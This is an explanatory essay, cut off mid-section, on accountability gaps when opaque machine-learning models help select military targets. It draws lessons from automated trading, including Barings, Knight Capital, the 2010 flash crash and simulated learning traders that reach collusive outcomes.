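# Accountability for opaque machine-learning decisions in warfare, and what automated trading teaches about it

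## Autonomous weapons, opaque models and what it means to be accountable

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Weapons that arguably fit this description have existed since the early 1990s. More recently, armed forces have built machine learning into them and into the software that advises attack planners, so a model whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect helps find targets. When such a system contributes to the deaths of people whom nobody should have attacked, a court, a parliament or a bereaved family will want to know who decided on the attack and who must answer for it. The sociologist Christian Borch has studied related difficulties that financial firms faced earlier with automated trading.

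### Weapons that select, weapons that people steer, software that advises

Governments define autonomous weapons in similar words. The US Department of Defense counts any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, including weapons that an operator supervises and can override (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adds in its provisional *Rolling text* (2025) that a weapon stays in the category even if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. An officer may therefore choose the type of target, the area and the hour, and the weapon is still autonomous if its software picks the particular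 vehicle. That officer may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where, as the Turkish channel A News pointed out in November 2026.

Israel's Harpy drone, which detects and destroys enemy radar transmitters, has arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. By contrast, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that waits in the air for a target and then dives into it), were mainly remotely piloted weapons. Human operators largely steered and aimed them from a distance, giving up control only at the final dive, when the guidance system could keep pursuing the selected target even if the data link failed.

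A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions while a human formally decides, and it need not be part of a weapon. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, and in October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) lists the ten projects' tasks, which include identifying targets on the battlefield, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. Such a tool counts as decision support as long as a person turns its output into an order.

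Writers on automation often classify these arrangements by the human's role. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, use the common terms. A human "in the loop" makes the decision after the algorithm makes a recommendation. A human "on the loop" can override an algorithm that otherwise acts on its own, and a human "out of the loop" cannot override individual decisions.

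The hardware alone does not show which of these applies. The American arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But Just Security, citing a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, reports that in practice the operator must still make the final decision on each target. Different orders could make the same drone autonomous without any change to its engineering, and an investigator who examined only the wreckage could not tell which orders had applied. There is already a dispute of this kind over the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya's civil war, and some analysts concluded that it had attacked without any data link to an operator. The manufacturer denies that it was fully autonomous.

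People also misunderstand one another about how much human involvement the rules require. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and think tanks keep citing an American requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The experts in Geneva prefer "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and many campaigners say "meaningful human control". None of these phrases has an agreed definition. The American one is deliberately vague because, as the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016, the right level of judgment varies with the environment. That wording may not last, since President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026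 telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### From sensor reading to target label

Not every autonomous weapon uses machine learning. A weapon that homes in on radar can compare the signal it receives with a stored list of signal characteristics, and if it hits the wrong transmitter an engineer can read the list and find the faulty entry. The V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, is reportedly different: its software uses AI to perceive, select and engage targets. (The claim that it is autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is hardly a neutral source.)

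The component that matters here is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Suppose it must label objects in a drone's video as "tank", "truck" or "bus". Each frame reaches the software as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each point. The classifier is a neural network, which means many layers of small calculations. Each calculation multiplies its inputs *x* by numbers called weights, *w*, adds them up with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

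output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs, and the last layer produces one score for each label. The scores might be 3 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for bus. A common final step raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives roughly 84 per cent for tank, 11 for truck and 4 for bus. If the developers have set the threshold at 80 per cent, the software labels the object a tank. The label then appears on somebody's screen in a decision-support system, or can set off an attack in an autonomous weapon.

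The weights start as arbitrary numbers, and a training program, not a person, adjusts them. Developers run the network on a large set of images that people have already labelled. After each batch, the program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions, the network gets most of its examples right. The percentages it gives must add up to 100 across the available labels, so a combine harvester, for which this classifier has no label, still receives a score as a tank, a truck or a bus, and that score may be high.

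An engineer can print out every weight in a network and repeat its calculation exactly, but no single weight stands for "has a turret". What the network has learned about turrets is spread over a great many weights, each of which also affects how it classifies other objects. Dowding and Taylor say ChatGPT performs 175 billion calculations for each word it produces, and they observe that a person who followed them all would only be repeating the machine's work. A target classifier may be far smaller and still be impossible to understand by reading its weights.

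Even a complete trace would not provide a reason, because the network may use a pattern that a person would not accept as one. Dowding and Taylor imagine a viewer who likes action films and an algorithm that predicts her choices from pictures of flames, smoke and damaged buildings. The predictions are good until the range of films changes. Similarly, if most of the tanks in a military network's training photographs stood on churned mud, the network may have learned to detect mud. It would then pass any test that used similar photographs, but wrongly detect tanks on a muddy farm.

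### Three reasons why people cannot see inside

A system is opaque when the people concerned cannot learn why it produced an output. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which discusses spam filters, credit scoring and other civilian systems, distinguishes three causes of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code even when it is public. The third is the way machine-learning models work and the scale at which they run, which makes them opaque to experts too.

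The distinction matters because each cause of opacity needs a different remedy. An organisation can cure secrecy by showing the code and data to an auditor, even if the auditor must keep them confidential. Training staff or hiring experts helps with illiteracy. Complexity is harder to remedy. Developers can choose a simpler model that people can interpret, though this sometimes reduces accuracy. They can also try to reverse-engineer the network or add a second program that explains its decisions afterwards, but Dowding and Taylor warn that such explanations are costly and necessarily incomplete. Someone who promises "transparency" for a military system therefore promises very little unless they say which of these obstacles they intend to remove, and for whom.

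### Delegating to an agent that nobody can question

Economists have a theory of what goes wrong when one party hands a task to another. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some authority to decide. Their case was the shareholder and the manager. If both look after their own interests, there is good reason to expect that the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can reward good conduct and pay for monitoring, a term that for Jensen and Meckling covers budget limits and operating rules as well as observation. The agent can spend resources on guarantees of good behaviour, which they call bonding. Some divergence will normally remain, and its cost to the principal is the residual loss:

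agency costs = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

The problem comes from unequal information. People delegate to a mechanic because the mechanic knows more about engines, and a customer who could check every step might as well do the repair. More monitoring reduces the loss, but past some point it defeats the purpose of delegating.

Dowding and Taylor apply this to algorithms, with some changes. An algorithm has no interests of its own and is not a moral agent, so it cannot cheat. It can still diverge from what its user wants, because the objective it optimises only approximates the user's aims. The information problem also changes, because a dishonest mechanic knows what the customer does not, whereas with a complex model perhaps nobody has the missing information. A commander can question a lieutenant and try to follow the answer. To the extent that this is impossible with a model, the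 commander loses a means of supervision that armies take for granted. Bonding is also lost, although the company that sold the software can still offer a warranty.

That company makes its own decisions and is often secretive. When the output is bad, the user may be unable to tell whether to blame the model's complexity or the company's choices. Monitoring also takes money and staff. Three of the ten officials in the GAO survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, KJZZ reports, and the Pentagon division that helps to teach its guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, but one would expect these officials to know.

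The theory counts only losses to the principal, which is an important limitation in war. Dowding and Taylor explicitly set aside harm to third parties who had no say in the use of the algorithm, and civilians under attack are such third parties. A weapon could serve its commander perfectly and still kill civilians unlawfully.

### Responsibility, liability, accountability

People use "responsibility", "liability" and "accountability" interchangeably, and arguments about autonomous weapons go wrong as a result. A person is morally responsible for a harm if others can fairly blame them for it, which usually depends on what they could foresee and control. Some philosophers hold that nobody meets this condition when an autonomous machine does harm, and call the result a responsibility gap. Legal liability exists where the law imposes a punishment or a duty to pay compensation. It can depend on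 blame, as it does in most criminal law, but a legislature can also make a manufacturer pay for damage that was nobody's fault.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. It need not be the actor's principal, so it can demand answers on behalf of people whom nobody consulted about an attack. The consequences range from a prison sentence to a ruined career, and they must be possible but need not follow. Transparency alone is not enough for Bovens, because publishing information does not oblige anyone to face questions from a particular forum. An accountability gap,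 then, exists when serious harm occurs and no person or body has to explain it and bear consequences.

In a hypothetical case, a decision-support tool labels a bus as an armoured vehicle, an officer approves the strike within seconds, and the passengers die. The officer may have had no way to notice the error and so deserve little blame, and there may be no crime for a court to find. An inquiry could still summon the general who fielded the tool, ask why the threshold was set where it was and why officers had only seconds, and end the general's career. The state could also pay the families promptly and never explain anything, but that would be compensation, not accountability.

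### The rules of war, and four answers

The law that such a forum would apply is international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules matter most for attacks:

- Distinction: the parties must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct attacks only at the military side.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.
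- Precautions: they must take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking what the target is.

A classifier's label helps with only part of the first rule. A label such as "tank, 84 per cent" doesn't show how many people are in the house next door or how much destroying the tank would be worth. Somebody has to judge both, either at the moment of attack or beforehand, when setting limits on where and when the weapon may operate. The GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed that IHL binds states, parties to conflict and individuals, and that nobody can transfer responsibility or accountability to a machine. This rules out holding the machine responsible, but it doesn't settle which people are.

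There are four competing positions on how to fill in the rest. The first is prohibition. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls for a treaty that both prohibits and regulates autonomous weapons, and the coalition Stop Killer Robots would ban those that target people or escape meaningful human control and restrict the others. The second, preferred by a number of governments, is to rely on existing law, which they consider adequate. The third is liability without fault, under which a state or a manufacturer would pay for the harm whether or not anyone could prove a mistake. The fourth is to build control and traceability into the system, so that people can intervene while it runs and can later reconstruct which data, settings and human decisions led to the outcome. The Pentagon's 2023 directive contains a version of this, requiring technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and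 explain.

A government could adopt more than one of these at once. Disagreements among their supporters depend largely on two factual questions: whether people who review a machine's output catch its errors, and whether anyone outside the armed force can find out who decided what.

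## What automated trading showed about opacity and delegation

The British merchant bank Barings collapsed in February 1995 because of one employee, Nick Leeson, who ran its futures subsidiary in Singapore. (A futures contract commits someone to buy or sell at a set price on a later date.) The case shows how delegation to a person can fail, since no algorithm was involved. Barings had authorised Leeson to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying on one and selling on the other, which carries little risk because the two positions largely cancel out. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), he also spent two and a half years making large, unauthorised one-way bets on Japanese shares and bonds, and hid the losses in secret accounts. By the end of 1994 he had lost more than £200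 million. Two months later his losses had reached £827 million, while the group's recorded capital was about £350 million.

In ScienceNordic's *Stock markets are facing a major challenge*, Borch treats Leeson's case as a textbook principal-agent problem, in which the bank delegated its money to an agent who exceeded his authority in the hope of a bonus. But Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that the official investigators could not determine why Leeson did it or whether he acted alone (Hansard, 1995).

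At Barings, Leeson controlled both the trading and the back office that processed the paperwork, and the bank had not acted on its own auditors' advice to separate the two. Managers in London sent him money without checking what it was for. They apparently believed they were lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral, and they did not ask how a supposedly riskless business earned such extraordinary profits. Nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for his activities throughout 1994.

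Leeson declined to cooperate with the inquiry, but within five months the investigators had worked out how he hid the losses and which of his superiors had neglected their duties. They could do this because much of the evidence was in audit reports, accounts and requests for money. The managers responsible left the bank, the Bank of England official most responsible for supervising it resigned, and Leeson went to prison. An inquiry can therefore hold people to account without a full explanation of the agent's reasoning, if the organisation around the agent has left records.

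### Rules that people write and rules that machines produce

Borch's *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* (2022) examines what changed when software took over the trader's job. It draws on 213 interviews with people involved in automated trading and compares two kinds of system. First-generation systems, which spread in the early 2000s, follow rules that people wrote. A trader studies the market and has an idea, which programmers turn into instructions of the form "if this happens, do that". For example, the program might buy a share when demand suddenly rises and sell it a fraction of a second later.

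Second-generation systems, which more and more firms have adopted since the mid-2010s, use machine learning to develop their own strategies. People still design the model and choose and clean its data, but nobody tells it which shares to buy, when, or how many. Borch, drawing on more than a decade of fieldwork, calls these systems "trading automatons" in his 2026 book *Trading Beyond Understanding* and describes them as increasingly opaque even to their designers.

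It is less clear how common second-generation algorithms are. Borch writes in ScienceNordic that they dominate financial markets, but in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, Min and Borch (2022) found that most of the algorithms used by brokers and trading firms still carried out human instructions. By some estimates, automated programs of all kinds send 99 per cent of the orders in certain markets.

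Borch uses "knowledge risk" to mean harm that arises from having, using or lacking certain knowledge, and this risk changes from one generation to the next. In a first-generation firm, someone usually has the missing knowledge, because a person wrote each rule and can say what it was for. But such firms often make their trading teams compete, and managers struggle to keep track of what each team has built. One team's algorithm may trade against another's, which can lose money and break the law.

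With a second-generation system there may be no such person. Borch found that the risks changed particularly when market conditions shifted dramatically. For example, a trader who has written a rule that works only while interest rates are low can remember that assumption and switch the program off when rates rise. A model trained on years of low rates may depend on the same assumption even though no one has stated it, and its owners may discover it only when they lose money. Drawing on 182 interviews, Hansen and Borch (2021) argue in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* that firms use machine learning to reduce their uncertainty about markets but acquire a new and deeper uncertainty about the models.

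The usual remedies for a principal-agent problem don't transfer easily to a model either, because it has no interests that a bonus or a contract could influence. Its developers can change the objective it optimises, much as an employer might redesign a bonus. But an objective that rewards profit will also reward profit from an illegal strategy, unless the developers have described that strategy in advance and built a way to detect it. Leeson knew that he was breaking his instructions, whereas a model can break the law without any instruction against it in its code. Borch warns that second-generation systems could learn to do so on their own.

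A risk manager at the investment firm Man AHL argues in *Robo traders not so different from us, says Man AHL risk chief* that overseeing learning algorithms resembles monitoring human portfolio managers. He has a point, since Leeson's superiors could have caught him by checking his positions, without knowing what he was thinking. The comparison is weaker in unfamiliar conditions, because a manager can ask a human trader what she is assuming but can't ask an opaque algorithm.

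Borch concludes that satisfactory regulation must wait until people can fully explain the internal workings of neural networks, which seems too strong. His interviews are good evidence that practitioners lack insight into their models, but they cannot show how much harm this causes compared with ordinary carelessness. The best-documented disaster in automated trading did not involve neural networks.

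### Knight Capital: a disaster with readable code

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

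Knight's router, a program, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. One of its old functions, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop it sending these smaller orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. As a result, Power Peg, if run, would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete, but the programmers did not retest it.

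In July 2012 Knight prepared for the New York Stock Exchange's new scheme for retail investors. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

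When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The flag switched on Power Peg on the eighth server, which then sent out child orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into four million trades. It ended up with a net $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold a net $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

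Starting at about 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw an enormous position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The limit was not connected to the router, so the orders continued. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, gave no automatic alarm, and lagged when trading was heavy. While the system was still trading, technicians tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

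An engineer could have read all the code involved. Power Peg consisted of a few human-written instructions, with no trained weights or learned strategy, and a single test in 2005 would have exposed the fault. People lost control of it because nobody checked the code, technicians had no procedure for when to disconnect the router, and no automatic limit stopped the orders. People can lose control of a system even when it isn't opaque, so a military accident involving a machine-learning model may not be due to the model's opacity.

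Knight was the first firm that the SEC (2013) punished under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of the orders they send. The SEC censured the firm, fined it $12 million, or under 3 per cent of what it had already lost, and made it hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The loss did Knight more harm than the fine. The firm could not recover, and a competitor soon acquired it. The order named no individual as a respondent. It found the chief executive's annual certification defective because he had certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error. The fine went to the US Treasury, and the order provided no compensation for traders who had traded at worse prices because of Knight's orders.

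### The flash crash of May 2010

The fault at Knight was in one firm's router. The earlier failure of American markets, on 6 May 2010, is harder to blame on anyone, because many firms' programs reacted to one another and much of what they did was what their owners had designed them to do.

A mutual fund based in Kansas City wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the fund's trader used an algorithm that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. On a quiet day, this might be a reasonable way to keep the sales from standing out, since high volume usually means plenty of buyers.

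That afternoon, high-frequency trading firms, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts, found too few other buyers, and began selling them to each other. The official report, quoted by Mother Jones (2010), called this a "hot-potato" effect. Trading the same contracts back and forth raised the volume even though there were few other buyers, and the fund's algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling more. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, and the price fell by more than 5 per cent in the last four and a half minutes.

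The fall then spread from futures to shares, where some of the firms' safety measures probably made it worse. Many trading firms receive prices directly from each exchange and check them against a slower public feed that combines all the exchanges. Their programs stop trading if the two differ, because the data may be wrong. That day the New York Stock Exchange's public data for several stocks ran more than 20 seconds late on average. The prices didn't match, so programs stopped trading as designed, and the falling market lost more of its buyers. Firms also use stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a certain level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger another firm's order.

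Markets lost about $1 trillion in value in less than half an hour, and some shares traded for a penny. Prices recovered after a five-second halt on the futures exchange. The official investigators thought the data checks had not played a dominant role. Later researchers disagreed, and Min and Borch side with them. They describe the crash as a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a disaster to which a system is prone because its parts interact in unexpected ways and leave people too little time to step in. They also cite estimates of about fourteen smaller crashes a day in US markets, although few people notice them.

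This kind of opacity does not fit neatly into Burrell's categories of secrecy, technical illiteracy and complex models. A firm may understand its own program fully and still be unable to predict what will happen when it interacts with thousands of others, since nobody has all the code. This opacity also makes blame hard to assign. The fund chose a crude algorithm, but selling a large holding is not in itself an offence, and the price would not have fallen so far if the other firms' programs had behaved differently.

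### Intent and causation

Market-abuse law developed in response to people who meant to deceive. One offence is spoofing, which US law defines as placing orders with the intent to cancel them. The orders show other traders false demand or supply, and their reactions move the price. Prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with spoofing and alleged that his deceptive orders had contributed to the flash crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

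Suppose a firm trains a model to maximise profit, and the model learns to place large orders and cancel them because doing so has tended to be profitable. The effect on other traders is the same as that of Sarao's orders, but nobody at the firm decided to deceive anyone. A prosecutor who searched the firm's emails might find only instructions to make money. The code of a first-generation program could itself be evidence of a plan to deceive, whereas a network's weights don't contain a statement of any plan.

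The lawyer Yavar Bathaee set out this problem in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018). He is as concerned about causation as about intent, because courts often ask whether a defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and the developers of a model that finds its own strategies may truthfully answer that they could not. Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. Courts would apply the ordinary tests of intent and causation when people supervise a transparent system, but would relax them and hold the firm liable more readily when it lets an opaque system act on its own. This would at least remove the incentive to prefer an opaque model.

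*Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, 2021) raises similar doubts about whether existing law can deter manipulation that trading systems learn on their own. This gap in the law is narrower in the European Union, where regulators can generally impose administrative penalties for orders that give misleading signals, without having to prove intent. They still have to identify the orders and connect them to the misleading signals.

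In Knight's case, the SEC did not have to show that anyone intended to send millions of bad orders, because the violation was the missing controls. The SEC did call the violation wilful, but explained in a footnote to its order that the word means only that a person "knows what he is doing", not that he knows he is breaking a rule. A regulator can penalise missing controls just as well when a model is opaque as when it is readable. This approach helps less against a firm that has all the required controls but whose model manipulates prices without exceeding their limits.

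### Collusion without an agreement

The problem is even starker in cartel law, which normally depends on finding an agreement. Economists had already shown that simple learning programs setting prices in a simulated market could settle on high prices and punish rivals that cut them, without communicating. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) asked in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* whether programs trading on a financial market could do the same.

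A simpler example than their model shows how traders can gain by holding back. Two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares they buy push the price up by $1. If they compete, each buys 4,000, at which point neither can do better by changing its own order. The price rises by $8, which leaves a gain of $4 a share, or $16,000 each. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises by $6 and each makes $18,000. But each is tempted to cheat, because a trader who buys 4,500 while the other buys 3,000 makes $20,250 and leaves the other with $13,500. When both hold back, other investors lose, because the price rises only halfway to the share's true value instead of two-thirds of the way.

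Dou and colleagues first worked out in theory when informed traders could sustain such restraint. They then replaced the traders with programs in a repeated simulated market based on a 1985 model by Albert Kyle. Some traders in it are informed and others trade at random, which makes it hard to tell from the price who has done what. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimated value, *Q*, for every action in every situation. After each round the program updates the entry for the action it has just taken:

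new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (profit + *γ* × best *Q* in the next situation)

Here *α* sets how far one result can shift the estimate, and *γ* sets how much future profit counts. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. It has no way to send messages to the other programs and no instruction to cooperate.

The programs nevertheless learned to trade less aggressively on their information than they would under competition, and earned more than competitive profits. Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms behind this. One is a price trigger. If the price moves more than restrained trading would explain, the programs trade aggressively for a while, which makes cheating unprofitable. The price trigger emerges when there is little random trading to obscure the signal and many of the other investors pay little attention to information.

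Under other conditions the cause is a flaw in learning that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. A program tries a bold trade, loses money through bad luck, rates the trade lower and seldom tries it again, so it never finds out that the trade was good on average. All the programs share this bias, so they all become too cautious and profit from their joint caution, without threats, punishment or anything else that resembles a conspiracy. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), this mechanism persists even in efficient markets. The paper also argues that a market can cope with many foolish traders if their errors are independent, but programs trained on similar data, or built on the same underlying model, may all make the same mistake.

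In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". He points out that colluding means having a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say themselves that there is none. His objection to the word is fair, especially for over-pruning. But the lack of an agreement also explains why a cartel authority might have no case, even though other investors would still bear the cost.

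A better reason for caution is that all this happened in a simulation. Hao Yang noted in his 2025 comments on *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that the research concerns how the programs behave once their learning has stabilised. Real markets may change before that happens, and real firms use more elaborate methods than a table of values. Researchers have begun to test some of those methods. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) concerns neural-network agents that carry out large orders. The experiments establish that trading programs that learn can reach such an outcome without anyone intending it, but not that they have done so in real markets.

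### What regulators required, and how far it helps

Regulators did not wait for explainable models. Most of the controls that they introduced after 2010 apply to any automated system, readable or not:

- **Limits before each trade.** The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset credit or capital thresholds.
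- **Testing and monitoring.** Under Article 17 of MiFID II, an EU directive on financial markets that took effect in 2018, firms must test their trading systems fully and monitor them properly.
- **Kill switches.** The EU's technical standards require firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.
- **Records.** American brokers must keep a written description of their controls. A German law of 2013 made firms tag their algorithms, so that regulators could find out which one had produced a particular trade.
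- **A named responsible firm.** The broker must control the risk of every order sent under its market identification, even when a customer directs the trading, and its chief executive must certify the controls each year.

Exchanges also pause trading when prices move too far too fast. In the weeks after the flash crash, the SEC worked with them on pauses for individual stocks.

Limits are the most convincing item on this list because people can cap what a program spends without understanding how it works. If Knight had linked its $2 million account limit to its router, the episode would have ended almost immediately, even if a neural network had sent the orders. The rule was already in force. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that it complied, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without asking what would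 happen if the router malfunctioned.

How quickly a kill switch stops a system depends on how quickly someone decides to use it. Min and Borch had unusual access to Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that trades entirely with machine learning and takes safety more seriously than most. In February 2017 a ship dragged its anchor across both of the undersea cables the firm used to monitor its trading system, which sat beside the exchange's computers in Illinois and kept trading. The staff followed their incident procedure, consulted the exchange, judged that a slower monitoring tool was not good enough, and pressed the switch. This took almost 30 minutes. Min and Borch acknowledge that it was not an emergency, and the firm would probably have acted faster in one, but Knight ruined itself in only 45 minutes.

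Firms commonly test a strategy on past data and then increase its size gradually. This catches many errors but reveals little about how the strategy would perform in a market unlike any in the data. Tyler Capital went further and hired a law firm to stage an imaginary disaster and a mock lawsuit, in which its staff had to account for what the system had done. MiFID II is less specific, requiring "suitable" risk controls and "appropriate" testing, and Min and Borch think a firm could comply on paper without making the market much safer.

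Controls inside each firm also do not ensure a stable market. In the flash crash, pausing was prudent for each firm but harmful when they all did it at once. Min and Borch suggest that market makers, the firms that commit to offering to buy and sell, should have a stronger duty to stay in a falling market. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required derivatives market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day. The SEC (2026) proposed to rescind the trade-through rule, which broadly prevents an exchange from trading at a worse price than another exchange displays. This would change how American exchanges depend on one another, and perhaps how trouble spreads between them, but the proposal does not address the controls that Rule 15c3-5 requires of brokers.

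The controls are least useful against a strategy that does harm through trades of ordinary size. If two learning programs held back on their trades, as in the experiments of Dou and colleagues, they would exceed no capital limit and give nobody a reason to switch them off. A regulator could use algorithm tags to identify the programs that placed the orders and the firms that owned them. The firms would then have to answer questions, but they could truthfully say that they had made no agreement, and they might be unable to explain their programs' trades.

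## Which of these problems carry over to military systems

The chain of delegation is longer in an armed force than in a trading firm. A trading firm's owners appoint managers, who employ the people who deploy a model. In the military case, the public and the legislature delegate to a government, the government to commanders, and commanders to the operators who use the software. The government also buys that software from a supplier, which trains the model. Anyone who investigates a wrongful strike has to work back through all these people, each of whom relied on somebody who knew more and may have wanted something different.

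### The military chain of delegation

Voters and legislators see little of how an autonomous weapon performs, partly because governments keep much of the evidence secret. Their interests can also differ from the government's. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) points out that unmanned systems keep soldiers out of danger, which lowers the political risk of using force, especially in democracies. A government could therefore start an operation that voters would have opposed if it had endangered their soldiers. It might also face fewer questions afterwards, because fewer voters would have lost a relative.

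When the government buys a system, it relies heavily on the supplier's account of what the model can do. According to *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), contractors and armed services both have reasons to exaggerate, and most policymakers would find their claims hard to check. This has a precedent in the 1980s, when the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. Parnas thought nobody could make the software reliable, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before the war in which it had to work. He complained that people had told him they agreed but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for some good research. He also thought the organisation in charge was too busy promoting the programme to judge the work.

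Orders lose precision on the way from the government to the weapon. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Soldiers may be told to defend themselves but not to start a war, and they can usually make sense of this. For an automated air defence, somebody has to turn the order into numbers, such as how close an unidentified aircraft may come before the system fires. A commander worried about the ship will want a larger distance than a government worried about starting a war. If the supplier delivers the software with a default of ten kilometres and nobody changes it, a programmer has chosen the distance, and the minister may never learn that there was a choice.

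Commanders can see that an operator approved a target but not how carefully she looked at it. She may be tired, or more afraid of missing a real threat than of approving a false one. Scharre worries that people who merely authorise automated attacks will come to feel less responsible for them. Still, armies have long experience with human operators. A commander can make the operator explain her decision, and a court martial can do the same later.

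The model has two principals, the operator who uses it and the supplier who built it. Dowding and Taylor borrow the term "double agents" for such algorithms, and give the example of a shopping website that steers customers towards products with a higher markup. A military supplier might, hypothetically, tune its software to recommend many targets, because a tool that finds only a few looks like poor value. An operator who received a large number of recommendations could not tell whether the enemy had brought up more vehicles, the supplier had lowered the threshold for recommending a target, or the model was wrong.

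### Three ways in which a model can fail its user

A human agent can lack the skill he claims to have, neglect the work or pursue his own interests. A model has no interests, but it can fail its user in similar ways. An army might, for example, buy a model to find rocket launchers hidden among villages.

The model may perform worse than the supplier claimed. For example, the supplier might advertise that it finds 95 launchers out of 100, when it finds only 70 on the army's own range. An independent test before purchase would expose this, so an inquiry would question both the supplier and the official who accepted the claim without testing it.

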